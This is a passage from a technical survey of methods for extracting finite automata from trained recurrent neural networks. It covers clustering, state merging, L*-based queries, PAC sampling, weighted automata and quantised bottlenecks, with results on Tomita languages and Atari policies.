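A grid divides empty regions as finely as crowded ones, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. K-means instead places its clusters where the hidden vectors are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies k-means to second-order networks trained on strings of 3 to 15 symbols from the seven Tomita languages. It clusters the hidden vectors, counts the transitions between clusters, keeps the most frequent transition for each cluster and input symbol, and minimises the resulting automaton.

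For each language, they trained ten networks, each from a different random starting hidden vector. They extracted one automaton from each network for each number of clusters from 3 to 15, making 130 extractions per language. They recovered the correct automaton every time for the first language, half the time for the third, and 75% of the time on average.

The number of clusters mattered most. Except in the first two languages, accuracy was low and erratic with fewer than eight clusters and improved greatly with more. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because the networks never saw strings shorter than three symbols during training and the extracted automata needed extra states as a result. For the third language they needed six states instead of five, so three, four or five clusters could not have worked. Those settings account for 30 of the 130 extractions, or nearly half of the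 failures. The extra states also show that the hidden vectors can reveal a quirk of the training data that is absent from the target language.

With enough clusters, the starting hidden vector made little difference. Wang and colleagues present this as an answer to Kolen, but it doesn't resolve his worry about nearby vectors in the same network. They trained ten networks from ten starting vectors, which shows that training reliably produces networks suitable for extraction. Testing Kolen's point would have required disturbing the hidden state of a trained network.

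Extraction was easier from larger networks. For the third language, extraction failed with five hidden units, whatever the number of clusters, but usually succeeded with more than 20. The amount of training needed depended on the language. The correct automaton for the third language could be extracted after 10 epochs, when the network still misclassified some short strings. For the fifth, it could be extracted only after 800 epochs, when the network stopped making mistakes.

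From 40 epochs on, the automaton extracted for the fourth language was correct and scored a perfect 1 on strings of 200 symbols. The network scored less than 0.01 on the same strings, although it was perfect on short ones. (The table calls these scores errors, but the text treats high values as good.) The automaton and the network must therefore disagree on long strings, even though the automaton's states came directly from the network's hidden vectors.

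Even incorrect automata are sometimes more accurate than their networks on long strings. Wang and colleagues extracted two faulty automata, for the third and fourth languages, from networks with only nine hidden units. The automata were 93% and 98% accurate on short strings. As the strings grew to 200 symbols, the automata made fewer errors and the networks made more. Their explanation is that nearly all long strings lie outside these languages, and the faulty automata reject most of them. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the mix of test strings.

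### Why some languages and networks are harder

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the 130 extractions per language with Elman networks, LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and a related design that approximates second-order multiplication. All the networks labelled their training strings perfectly. On the fifth and sixth Tomita languages, however, only the two multiplicative designs ever yielded a correct automaton. (The sixth language contains the strings in which the numbers of the two symbols differ by a multiple of three.)

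To explain the difference between languages, they measured the average number of symbol changes needed to turn a string into one with the opposite label. They averaged accepted and rejected strings separately, then took the mean of the two averages. For the fifth and sixth languages, the result is exactly 1 at every length they tabulate, so a network has to keep track of every symbol. For the first two languages, it is 4 at length 14 and keeps growing with length, so a network can often reject a string without tracking it exactly.

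The difference between networks is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that LSTMs and GRUs may not keep the vectors for different states in separate parts of the hidden space. This is unlikely to be true in general, because Muškardin and colleagues found that linear classifiers separated the states perfectly in most networks. A simpler possibility is that 15 clusters were too few.

An experiment by Merrill and Tsilivis supports this explanation, at least for Elman networks. Using k-means with 20 clusters, they recovered the correct automata for the first six Tomita languages, including the two on which Elman networks had failed, so those failures were not inherent to Elman networks. They also trained their networks on more informative data, strings of 100 symbols with the correct answer after every symbol, so the number of clusters may not be the only reason for the better results.

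### Splitting groups until the conflicts disappear

A majority vote discards transitions that the network really made. Other methods take a conflict as a sign that a group needs dividing.

In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici divided up the hidden states with an algorithm called CrySSMEx. It starts with all the hidden vectors in one machine state. In each round, it splits machine states whose output or next state is ambiguous and merges those that are indistinguishable in the observed data. It stops when the machine is deterministic. They applied it to a network that predicted the next word in an artificial language of 30 words and had 1,000 units in its main recurrent layer. They collected the hidden vectors from 200 sentences.

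The early machines were the most useful for understanding the network. After one round, the machine had five states and showed the network's simple strategy of nearly always predicting "that" after a noun. After two rounds, it had seven states, which distinguished singular nouns from plural ones. The algorithm needed 38 rounds to remove every conflict, and by then the machine was accurate but very hard to read. It was large partly because CrySSMEx will split a state over a transition that occurs only once in the data.

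*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a method that refines all the groups at once. It links hidden vectors within a distance ε of each other, makes each connected set a state, and then merges states until the machine is deterministic. If there is an inconsistency, it halves ε and starts again. This eventually produces a consistent machine, because a small enough ε gives every distinct vector its own state, and a deterministic network cannot move from the same vector to two places on the same symbol. In the worst case, though, the machine is just a record of the sampled runs. It is a better sign if the extracted machine stops changing as the sample grows, as it did in the paper's experiments.

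### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis started with a separate state for every history and merged similar ones. They adapted this approach, called state merging, from research on learning grammars from examples. It does not require choosing the number of states in advance.

Extraction starts with a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of the sampled strings. The string ab contributes three states, for the empty string, a and ab, with an arrow from each to the next. Each state stores the network's hidden vector after reading that prefix and whether the network accepts it. The tree reproduces the network's answers on the sampled strings and their prefixes but lacks the arrows to read any other string.

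The algorithm merges two states if both accept or both reject, and if their hidden vectors h₁ and h₂ satisfy

cos(h₁, h₂) > 1 − κ.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Merrill and Tsilivis usually set κ to 0.01, which allows angles of up to about 8 degrees. The merged state keeps one of the two vectors and all the arrows of both states. Merging a state with one of its own successors creates a loop, which lets the automaton handle strings longer than any in the sample.

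The threshold makes sense if every tanh unit is close to −1 or 1, a condition called saturation. If two fully saturated vectors of d units differ in one unit, their cosine is 1 − 2/d. These networks have 100 units, so the cosine is 0.98 and a threshold of 0.99 keeps the two vectors apart. With 500 units, the cosine would be 0.996 and the same threshold would merge them.

Merrill and Tsilivis prove a similar result for networks that are nearly saturated. Scale each vector to length 1, and let ε be the most that it can differ from its saturated version. Two vectors that pass the cosine test are then sure to have the same saturated version if

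√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε).

With d = 100 and κ = 0.01, ε must be below about 0.03. Merrill and Tsilivis did not need to measure saturation to choose κ, because a very small value worked in practice.

They also say that comparing the accept and reject labels guarantees that merging preserves the network's answers on the sample, but this depends on κ being small enough that merged vectors lead to the same answers. Suppose that the vectors for b and bb in the two-counter network were close enough to merge. The labels would allow it, since both histories are rejecting. The merged state would have two arrows for b, one back to itself and one to the accepting state for bbb. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a string if any path leads to acceptance, so this one would accept bb, which the network rejects.

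In the main experiment, they built each tree from 300 strings of 10 symbols and tested the automaton on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. They repeated this with five different samples. For the first six Tomita languages, every extracted automaton was correct. For the seventh, which consists of at most four runs of identical symbols starting with b's, average accuracy was 99.62%, and three of the five automata were correct. K-means reached only 57.35% on that language. The networks made no errors on held-out strings, so these results don't show whether the method would also reproduce a network's mistakes.

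If the merging threshold κ is too loose, the extracted automaton can be wrong. On the second Tomita language, which consists of repetitions of ab, κ = 0.5 gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the merged automaton was correct but had many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states.

More data helped with every language. About 25 strings were enough for the fifth language. For the seventh, the method first found the correct automaton with 135 strings but still sometimes missed it with 500.

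Longer training helped too, even after the network had stopped making errors. On the sixth language, a network was perfect on its validation strings after 2 epochs, but after 20 the method could extract the correct automaton from far fewer strings. For the first six languages, the number of states left after merging, before minimisation, also tended to fall as training continued. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that growing weights push the units towards saturation, which moves different vectors for the same state closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe later observed similar merging during training, but they explain it by how nearby vectors interact rather than by saturation.

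### Inputs from a very large or infinite alphabet

A prefix tree needs a separate branch for each distinct symbol. If a network's inputs are measurements, almost every input is a new number, so almost no two strings would share a branch. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extended state merging to such networks by labelling each arrow with a set of inputs. The resulting automata are lattice automata in which each set is a box, with one interval for each coordinate of the input.

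The user first divides all possible inputs into a finite number of classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. Inputs in the same class follow the same branch of the tree. In one example, four runs begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3. They produce a single arrow with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. The arrow leads to a single state, which stores the smallest box that contains all four hidden vectors.

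The algorithm then merges states with the same label if the centres of their boxes have a high enough cosine similarity, and it enlarges the merged state's box to cover both. The centre of a large box may be far from every vector the network produced, so comparing centres is less closely tied to the network than comparing individual vectors.

Classes that are too coarse cause the same problem as a coarse grid. If two runs pass through the same sequence of classes but the network accepts only one of them, no automaton built on those classes can match the network on both, so the user must choose finer classes. The finished automaton accepts every sampled run that the network accepts, but it may also accept strings that the network rejects.

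Slimi and colleagues compared their method only with that of Merrill and Tsilivis. Their automata had 100% fidelity on all seven of the original Tomita languages. These figures replace earlier ones that were affected by implementation errors. For the sixth language, the network was 99.89% accurate, but the three-state automaton extracted from it had 100% fidelity. The correct three-state automaton would disagree with the network wherever the network is wrong, so the two figures probably come from different test strings.

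They also created versions of the seven languages that take numbers as inputs. In the fifth, for example, a string must contain an even number of negative numbers and an even number of numbers from 0 to 10. Fidelity was again 100%, and the automata had the same numbers of states as before. However, membership in these languages depends only on which interval each number falls into. If the user's classes match those intervals, the problem is essentially the original one with two symbols. A harder test would use a network whose important boundaries are unknown. Slimi and colleagues leave practical applications such as time series forecasting to future work.

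### Histories outside the sample

These methods link each extracted state to a set of the network's hidden vectors. When minimisation merges states, it combines their sets. If the extracted automaton contains two counters, a researcher can examine the vectors to check how the network stores each count. An automaton built only from the network's answers does not link its states to hidden vectors.

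The vectors give no direct evidence about histories that the researcher never sampled. If no string in the sample for the two-counter network has more than two b's, the network never reads b in state T or Q, so the data cannot show where the b transitions from those states lead. CrySSMEx treats such transitions as dead, and *Differentiable Exact Learning* leaves them undefined. Omlin and Giles's search fills them in by trying every symbol from every state, but it uses only one representative vector for each state.

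Even an automaton with no missing arrows may be wrong about longer strings. In the network that counts by halving a value, the vectors after ten and eleven a's are close together, so a rule that merges nearby vectors would merge them and create a loop. These methods can therefore return a finite automaton even when none matches the network.

Tests on longer strings can expose such errors. Merrill and Tsilivis tested their automata on strings up to five times as long as those in the prefix tree, which is good evidence that the loops were right for strings of that length. A random sample can still miss a rare string on which the automaton and the network disagree.

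## Extraction by asking the network questions

A trained network can label any string, including strings that no sample contains, so query-based extraction chooses each new string based on what the earlier answers did not settle. Most query-based methods build on L* (read "L star"), Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning regular languages.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

L* learns an unknown regular language by sending two kinds of query to a source of answers called the teacher. For a membership query, L* submits a string and the teacher replies whether it is in the language. For an equivalence query, L* submits an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it accepts exactly the strings in the language or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

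The algorithm keeps the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. Each row stands for a history u and each column for a continuation v, and the entry is 1 if uv is in the language and 0 if not. Two histories with different rows cannot be equivalent, because any column where they differ is a continuation that distinguishes them. If their rows are the same, they may be equivalent, or the table may lack a column that would separate them.

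Some histories are main rows, which supply the states of the automaton. The table also has a row for each main history extended by one symbol. Before L* can propose an automaton, the table must meet two conditions:

- It is closed if every extended history has the same row as some main history. If one does not, it represents a new state, and L* makes it a main row.
- It is consistent if, whenever two main histories have the same row, adding the same symbol to both gives equal rows again. If adding a symbol s produces rows that differ in column v, L* adds the continuation sv as a new column, which separates the two histories.

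The distinct main rows then become the states. The automaton starts in the row of the empty string, and on symbol s it moves from the row of u to the row of us. A state is accepting if its row's entry for the empty continuation is 1. Closure guarantees that each next state exists, and consistency guarantees that there is only one.

Take the strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's, and write ε for the empty string. L* starts with ε as its only main row and its only column, and queries ε, a and b. The language contains ε and b but not a, so the row for a matches no main row and the table is not closed. L* makes a a main row and queries aa and ab:

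| History | Entry for continuation ε |
|---|---|
| ε (main) | 1 |
| a (main) | 0 |
| b | 1 |
| aa | 1 |
| ab | 0 |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two main rows differ. The resulting automaton has two states. It switches state on a and stays in the same state on b. The automaton is correct, so L* finishes after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

### How counterexamples add states

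After the same five queries on the two-counter machine, L* proposes a two-state automaton that wrongly accepts ba. A standard way to use a counterexample is to make it and all its prefixes main rows. After this step, the histories a and b have the same row, but the machine accepts aa and rejects ba, so the table is inconsistent and L* adds the continuation a as a column.

The second proposal has three states and accepts the strings with an even number of a's and no b's. This is the same wrong automaton that a coarse grid gave in the previous section. The counterexample bbb leads to a proposal with five states, which still merges Q and U. The counterexample babab separates those two states and completes the automaton.

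Every counterexample adds at least one state to the next proposal. The proposals never have more states than the minimal automaton, because different rows belong to inequivalent histories. Learning a language with n classes of histories therefore takes at most n − 1 counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues add that each proposal is the smallest automaton that fits all the answers so far, and that the running time is polynomial in the number of states, the number of symbols and the length of the longest counterexample.

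### Why a network cannot confirm an automaton

Running the network once on a string answers a membership query. An equivalence query can't be answered this way, because the shortest string on which the network and the proposed automaton disagree could be any length. *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud) notes that the problem is undecidable in general. Practical methods search for a counterexample and accept the proposed automaton if they don't find one.

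Any counterexample the search returns is a real disagreement, which anyone can check by running the network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* points out that concrete inputs to the network therefore justify every state in the final automaton. Unlike clustering, L* cannot create surplus states that survive minimisation, but if the search misses a counterexample, the automaton may have too few states.

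### Comparing two descriptions of the network

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav were the first to use L* on a recurrent network. To search for counterexamples, they compare the automaton that L* proposes with a second, rougher description of the network. This comes from dividing the hidden space into regions and following one representative vector from each region, as Omlin and Giles did. Both descriptions may be wrong, but if they disagree, at least one of them is. The search runs as follows:

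1. Explore the regions from the network's starting vector, and make the same moves in the proposed automaton.
2. If the network and the proposed automaton label the current string differently, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
3. If two strings w₁ and w₂ reach the same region but different states of the proposed automaton, find a continuation s that separates those states, and run the network on w₁s and w₂s.
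4. If the proposed automaton mislabels either string, return that string as a counterexample.
5. If it labels both correctly, the network itself distinguishes the two histories. The region is too coarse, so split it between the two hidden vectors and explore again.
6. If the exploration finishes without a conflict, accept the proposed automaton.

Suppose one region of the two-counter network contains the vectors for R and T, and L* has proposed its five-state automaton. The exploration reaches the region first with b and then with bb, which lead to different states of the automaton. Appending b to each string gives bb, which the automaton rejects, and bbb, which it accepts. The network also rejects bb and accepts bbb, so the method splits the region.

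Weiss and colleagues split a region by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The boundary can be curved. Each split adds only one region, however many hidden units the network has.

The two descriptions can also agree when both are wrong. The coarse grid has four regions and puts R in the same region as T, and Q in the same region as U. With this grid, the exploration finds no conflict with the three-state automaton that accepts no b's, so the method accepts that automaton.

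Weiss and colleagues use two safeguards against this. The first split cuts the space along the ten coordinates in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which can create 1,024 regions at once. Before accepting an automaton, they also test it on either 100 random strings of up to ten symbols or two strings, one known to be accepted and one known to be rejected. About one in nine of the random strings would expose the three-state automaton, so a hundred would almost certainly be enough. Without these safeguards, average fidelity on networks trained on five-state languages with three symbols fell from 100% to about 64%, and the automata had about two states.

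### Small regular languages

For each of the seven Tomita languages, the method recovered the correct automaton from a GRU with 50 hidden units in under a second. This is weak evidence that comparing descriptions helps, because L* also succeeded on all seven using only random strings to find counterexamples, in about ten seconds each.

The harder test used 30 random automata with five or ten states and 180 two-layer networks with 50, 100 or 500 units per layer. Wherever every network in a test setting had perfect test accuracy, the extracted automata had perfect fidelity, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. Weiss and colleagues ran a grid and k-means on the same networks. These are the averages for the ten LSTMs with 500 units per layer, trained on ten-state languages with three symbols:

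| Method | Time (seconds) | States | Fidelity on strings of 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* with two descriptions | 16 | 10.0 | 100% |
| Grid, two intervals per unit | 503 | 64,720 | No string covered |
| K-means, up to 31 clusters | 251 | 11.6 | 89% |

The grid method timed out before it had found enough transitions to process a string of even 50 symbols. The comparison with k-means is less decisive because, even in its best setting, k-means could use only about three clusters per automaton state, and Muškardin and colleagues later found that even eight were often too few. On the corresponding GRUs, k-means reached 99% fidelity.

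Imperfect networks were much harder for L*. LSTMs with 50 units per layer averaged 91% accuracy on the ten-state languages, and the automata extracted from them averaged 68 states, with fidelities of about 90%. For LSTMs that were only 74% accurate, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average size of the automata from 116 states to 810, but fidelity on long strings rose only from 85% to 90%. The search for counterexamples took less than 1.5 seconds on average, and L* spent most of the time filling its table. No small automaton matches a network that makes many irregular mistakes, and L* cannot ignore those mistakes.

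### Rare strings and hidden mistakes

The advantage over random testing appears when informative strings are rare. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of letters and balanced parentheses. No finite automaton recognises this language, because it would have to count unlimited nesting, but one can handle nesting up to a fixed depth. For depth 8 it needs ten states, one for each depth from 0 to 8 and a sink.

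Both versions of the search had 400 seconds:

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Greatest nesting depth | Fidelity on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Two descriptions | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Two descriptions | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

Comparing the descriptions produced short counterexamples such as (()) and ((())), each nested one level deeper than the last, and took at most 14 seconds per counterexample. The random search on the LSTM took 231 seconds to find its third counterexample, which was full of irrelevant letters.

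Late in the GRU's extraction, one counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. The GRU had labelled all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, and the random search never found such a mistake. The next automaton showed that the network stopped following the balancing rule at that string's nesting depth.

The email network described earlier, which accepts "25.net", also accepts "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". The query method found each of these within four seconds, while a random search found nothing new in 400 seconds. But the extraction as a whole failed. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. A query method can therefore help debug a network even when it cannot produce an automaton that explains the network's behavior.

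### Simpler boundaries

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, from City St George's and the University of East Anglia, replaced the support vector machines with flat boundaries. Their paper carries no date but cites work from 2024. For two conflicting hidden vectors h₁ and h₂, the boundary consists of the points x with

(h₂ − h₁) · (x − (h₁ + h₂)/2) = 0.

Every vector thus goes to the side of the closer of the two, and the method needs no training to find the boundary. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested it on LSTMs and GRUs with 16 hidden units, trained on the Tomita languages and 20 other small regular languages, and allowed ten seconds for each extraction. They report perfect fidelity for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. Extraction was significantly faster than with support vector machines.

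For the fifth Tomita language, half of the strings the LSTM accepted were not in the language, and the extracted automaton reproduced all of the LSTM's labels, including the errors. Extraction did worst on the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The minimal automaton for that language needs 32 states to remember the last five symbols, but the one extracted from the LSTM had 28 states and 68% fidelity.

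These results come from an easier setting than those of Weiss and colleagues. The networks were much smaller, and the test strings were at most 15 symbols long, or 10 for languages with a three-symbol alphabet. The method searches for counterexamples by checking strings in order of length, so the fidelity test partly repeats that search.

### Sampling with a guarantee

In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine (2018) studied how many strings are needed for the random search that Weiss and colleagues used as a comparison. Their method doesn't use hidden vectors, so it works on any model that labels strings, and it gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

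The user chooses a probability distribution D over strings, a tolerated rate of disagreement ε and a tolerated risk δ. For each equivalence query, the method draws strings independently from D and accepts the proposed automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, an automaton accepted in this way disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of the strings from D. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, give a sample size for the i-th equivalence query that achieves this:

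n(i) = (1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

This result is stated for trees, but the same reasoning applies to strings. If an automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of D, the chance that n strings drawn independently from D all miss the disagreement is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). Using n(i) strings for the i-th equivalence query keeps this chance to at most δ/2ⁱ, so the total risk is at most δ however many queries L* makes. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the first equivalence query needs 530 strings and the tenth needs 1,154.

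The guarantee covers only the distribution D. If D consists of random strings of four symbols over the 26 letters and two parentheses, the string (()) has a probability of one in 614,656. An automaton that handles only one level of nesting therefore passes easily, even if the network handles eight. If D contains no string longer than 100 symbols, the guarantee does not cover longer ones. A low rate of disagreement also does not make an automaton useful for debugging, since a well-trained network by definition rarely makes mistakes.

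An automaton can also agree with the network on nearly all strings and still lack its independent parts. Suppose a network tracks the ten parities described earlier and accepts only when all ten are even. Its minimal automaton has 1,024 states and accepts about one in 1,024 long random strings. A single-state automaton that rejects everything disagrees with it on less than 0.1% of those strings, well within a tolerance of 1%, but has none of the ten parts. L* would not propose exactly this automaton, since its first query shows that the network accepts the empty string. However, the guarantee allows L* to stop before it finds all ten parities.

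### Grammars and trees for nested strings

If a network's language is not regular, L* never finishes, but the automata it proposes may still show a pattern. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next symbol in strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. To get yes-or-no answers, they treated a string as accepted if the network gave each of its symbols, and then the end of the string, a probability of at least 0.1. In 400 seconds, L* proposed larger and larger automata, the last of which were correct for up to 20 a's.

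Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, turn such a series into a grammar. Each automaton tends to be the previous one with another copy of some small pattern attached. Their algorithm takes the first automaton as the initial pattern. It then compares neighbouring automata to find the new copy and where it attaches, and derives rules that generate the whole series. Yellin and Weiss also added a version that tolerates noise, because automata from real networks deviate from the pattern.

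Another approach learns from trees, which show the nesting directly. In the tree for a string of parentheses, each opening parenthesis has one branch for its contents and another for its partner and whatever follows. A tree automaton works upwards from the leaves, giving each node a state based on its symbol and its branches' states. L* can learn such automata if the rows of its table are trees and the columns are larger trees with a gap for the row's tree. Barbot and colleagues did this for recurrent networks in 2021, searching the hidden states for counterexamples. Da Silva and Yovine instead tested random trees, with the guarantee above.

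Da Silva and Yovine trained only a transformer, which has no hidden state passed from step to step, so their results are not comparable with those for RNNs. But the results show a weakness of query methods. The original approach treats every unbalanced string as rejected without checking the network, and it produced a perfect two-rule grammar for balanced parentheses. When they ran the transformer on 78 unbalanced cases from the same extraction, it accepted 33.

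### Networks that output probabilities

Many networks output a probability for each possible next symbol or label. Thresholds turn these probabilities into yes-or-no answers but discard most of the information. A weighted automaton keeps this information by attaching a number, called a weight, to every arrow. Slimi and colleagues consider weighted automata better suited to a network's probabilistic behaviour and DFAs better suited to deterministic behaviour.

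For each symbol s, the weights form a matrix E(s), whose entry in row q and column q′ is the weight of moving from state q to state q′. A row vector I gives the starting weights and a column vector T the final ones. The weight of a string s₁s₂…sₙ is

I · E(s₁) · E(s₂) · … · E(sₙ) · T.

A DFA is the special case in which I has a single 1, each row of each matrix has a single 1, T marks the accepting states, and all other entries are 0.

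The query-based approach adapts L*. A 2019 method by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav fills the L* table with probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Two rows almost never match exactly, so the method treats histories as the same state if their probabilities differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Each state still has one next state for each symbol. Other researchers use spectral learning, which factorises a table of the network's numerical outputs into the matrices of a weighted automaton. In 2020, Okudono and colleagues combined spectral learning with an adapted version of the search through hidden states.

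Zhang, Du and colleagues, in *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), went back to clustering. They run the network on its training data, cluster the hidden vectors and count the moves between clusters. The weight of an arrow is the share of moves that took it:

E(s)[q, q′] = (moves from q to q′ on s) / (all moves from q on s).

On the coarse grid for the two-counter network, the cell that contains R and T would lead on b either back to itself or to P, each with a weight of about 0.5. The automaton now shows the conflict, but it no longer tracks the count. After bb it would accept with probability about 0.5, while the network always rejects. Such an automaton is also not deterministic, so it is not directly suitable for the exact test for independent parts.

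Zhang and colleagues base the number of clusters on the network's decisions. For each output, they note the most probable labels and the range into which each probability falls, and they use one cluster for each distinct combination that occurs in the data. They also address two known weaknesses of clustering. They make each state a pair of the current and previous clusters, which restores some of the lost context. If a word was never seen in a given state, they use the transitions of the most similar word that was seen there.

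One example is a 42-state automaton for a network that classifies news. Before it reads the word "health", the automaton gives a weight of 0.89 to a state whose most likely label is US news. The word moves most of this weight to two other states. One of them, which ends up with a weight of 0.44, predicts the health label with 94% probability and leads back to itself on "health".

On ten datasets from a sequence prediction competition, the automata that Zhang and colleagues extracted by clustering made the same top prediction as the network 75% of the time on average, or 83% with paired states. Automata from the weighted version of L* did so 59% of the time. Weighted L* took 427 seconds on average, compared with 54 for clustering without paired states. L* did better on some small synthetic languages. On two of them, it scored 0.97 and 0.96 for ranking the likely next symbols, while clustering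 without paired states scored 0.70 and 0.75.

Only clustering was practical with real text. Zhang and colleagues could not get the weighted L* to run on two classification tasks with vocabularies of about 17,000 and 25,000 words. The automata they built by clustering agreed with the networks on 77% and 86% of the test inputs.

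## Extraction through a learned discrete code

Another approach changes the network so that its hidden state can take only a limited number of values, whereas clustering and queries leave the trained network as it is. Each value that occurs becomes a state of the automaton, and the transitions come from recording how the network moves between these values as it processes inputs. The automaton then describes the altered network, which may not behave like the original.

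### Quantised bottlenecks

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) applied this idea to networks that play video games. Such a network, called a policy, receives an observation at each step, usually a video frame, and chooses an action. The matching automaton is a Moore machine, in which every state has an output (here an action) instead of an accept or reject label.

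Their main tool is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. An encoder E produces the values in that layer, and a decoder D turns them back into an approximation of the input. In a quantised bottleneck, each unit of the narrow layer is rounded to −1, 0 or 1:

b(x) = D(quantise(E(x))).

With B units there are 3^B possible codes. An ordinary tanh unit is steepest at zero, which makes it hard for training to settle on the middle value. Koul and colleagues therefore used 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat at zero. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training computes gradients as if the rounding step were absent.

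The conversion has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden vectors, along with the features that its image-processing layers compute from each frame.
2. Train one bottleneck on the hidden vectors and another on the features.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that hidden vectors and features pass through them on the way to the next update.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the altered network to match the original network's probabilities for each action.
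5. Run the altered network, record which code follows which, and minimise the resulting machine.

The features need their own bottleneck because an automaton needs a finite alphabet and few frames are identical. Koul and colleagues tried to train discrete networks for Atari games from scratch, but these networks never played well, so the researchers started from ordinary trained networks.

On three artificial tasks with known minimal machines of 4 or 10 states, the method recovered the exact machine in 11 of 12 settings. On the Tomita languages, a bottleneck of 16 units gave the correct automaton for every language except the sixth, where it gave 11 states instead of three. A code that is too small loses information, as a coarse grid does, and with eight units extraction also failed on the fifth language. The network was perfectly accurate on that language, but the extracted machine had 115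 states and was 96% accurate.

A discrete code does not necessarily separate a network's counters. Two bottleneck units have nine possible codes, enough for the six states of the two-counter machine. But the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the hidden vectors, which does not require it to use one unit for each counter.

### Machines for Atari games

For six Atari games, Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes. The ranges below cover all four:

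| Game | Score of original network | States before minimisation | States after minimisation | Score of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,040–1,430 |

In Breakout and Space Invaders, the altered networks lost a large part of their score even after fine-tuning. Koul and colleagues traced this to poor reconstruction of rare moments. After clearing the first board in Breakout, a player must press the fire button to continue, but the altered network never did and ran out of time. An autoencoder with a low average error can still fail at such a moment, which occurs once in a game but determines half the score.

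A matching score is also weaker evidence than fidelity, especially in these deterministic versions of the games, where the same actions always produce the same frames. A machine that replays the actions from one successful game would get a perfect score.

### Why a minimal machine can mislead

The small machines seemed to show how each policy used its memory. In the minimal machine for Pong, the next state depends only on the current observation, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy used no memory. The minimal machine for Bowling has a single observation symbol, so they concluded that the policy did not use the screen and took a fixed sequence of actions.

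Two of the three researchers later questioned the value of minimal machines. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) found that minimisation merged states that meant different things to a person. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state of the minimal machine handled both frames from early in the game, with rewards everywhere, and frames from near the end, with few left. Minimisation can merge such states because it only has to preserve the machine's actions.

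Their figures also suggest a more serious problem, which is that minimisation made fixed sequences of actions look like responses to the screen. They counted decision points, which are states where different observations lead to different next states. One machine for Pong had 383 states and no decision points, so its observations never affected what it did next. After minimisation it had three states, all of them decision points. For Boxing, the number of decision points rose from 0 to 19.

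The likely cause is that the transition tables are almost empty. The Pong machine had 383 states and 369 observation symbols, so a full table would have over 141,000 entries, and the recorded games fill only a small fraction of them. The minimisation algorithm, published by Paull and Unger in 1959, is designed for incomplete tables and can fill the gaps in any way that allows a merger. If two states have the same action and never receive the same observation, the algorithm can merge them, but the merged state then has to use the observation to choose between their successors. This process could have produced the "no memory" reading of Pong.

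Lunar Lander, a task with random variation, supports this explanation. Exact minimisation would preserve every action and therefore the score, but the two minimal machines scored 165 and 147, down from 180 and 205 before minimisation. Random variation produces combinations of state and observation that don't appear in the recorded runs, and the merged machine's actions for these combinations depend on how the algorithm filled the gaps. Minimisation can also affect whether a machine splits into independent parts.

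Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the large machine and simplified only the way they drew it. They used four reductions:

- They replaced a chain of states without any choices by a single arrow labelled with its length.
- They unrolled loops that the machine goes round only once per visit, which look like choices in a diagram but aren't.
- They merged parallel arrows between the same two states into one arrow labelled with the number of observations.
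- They collapsed the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect.

None of these changes what the machine does. In a Bowling machine with 630 states, only five turned out to be decision points.

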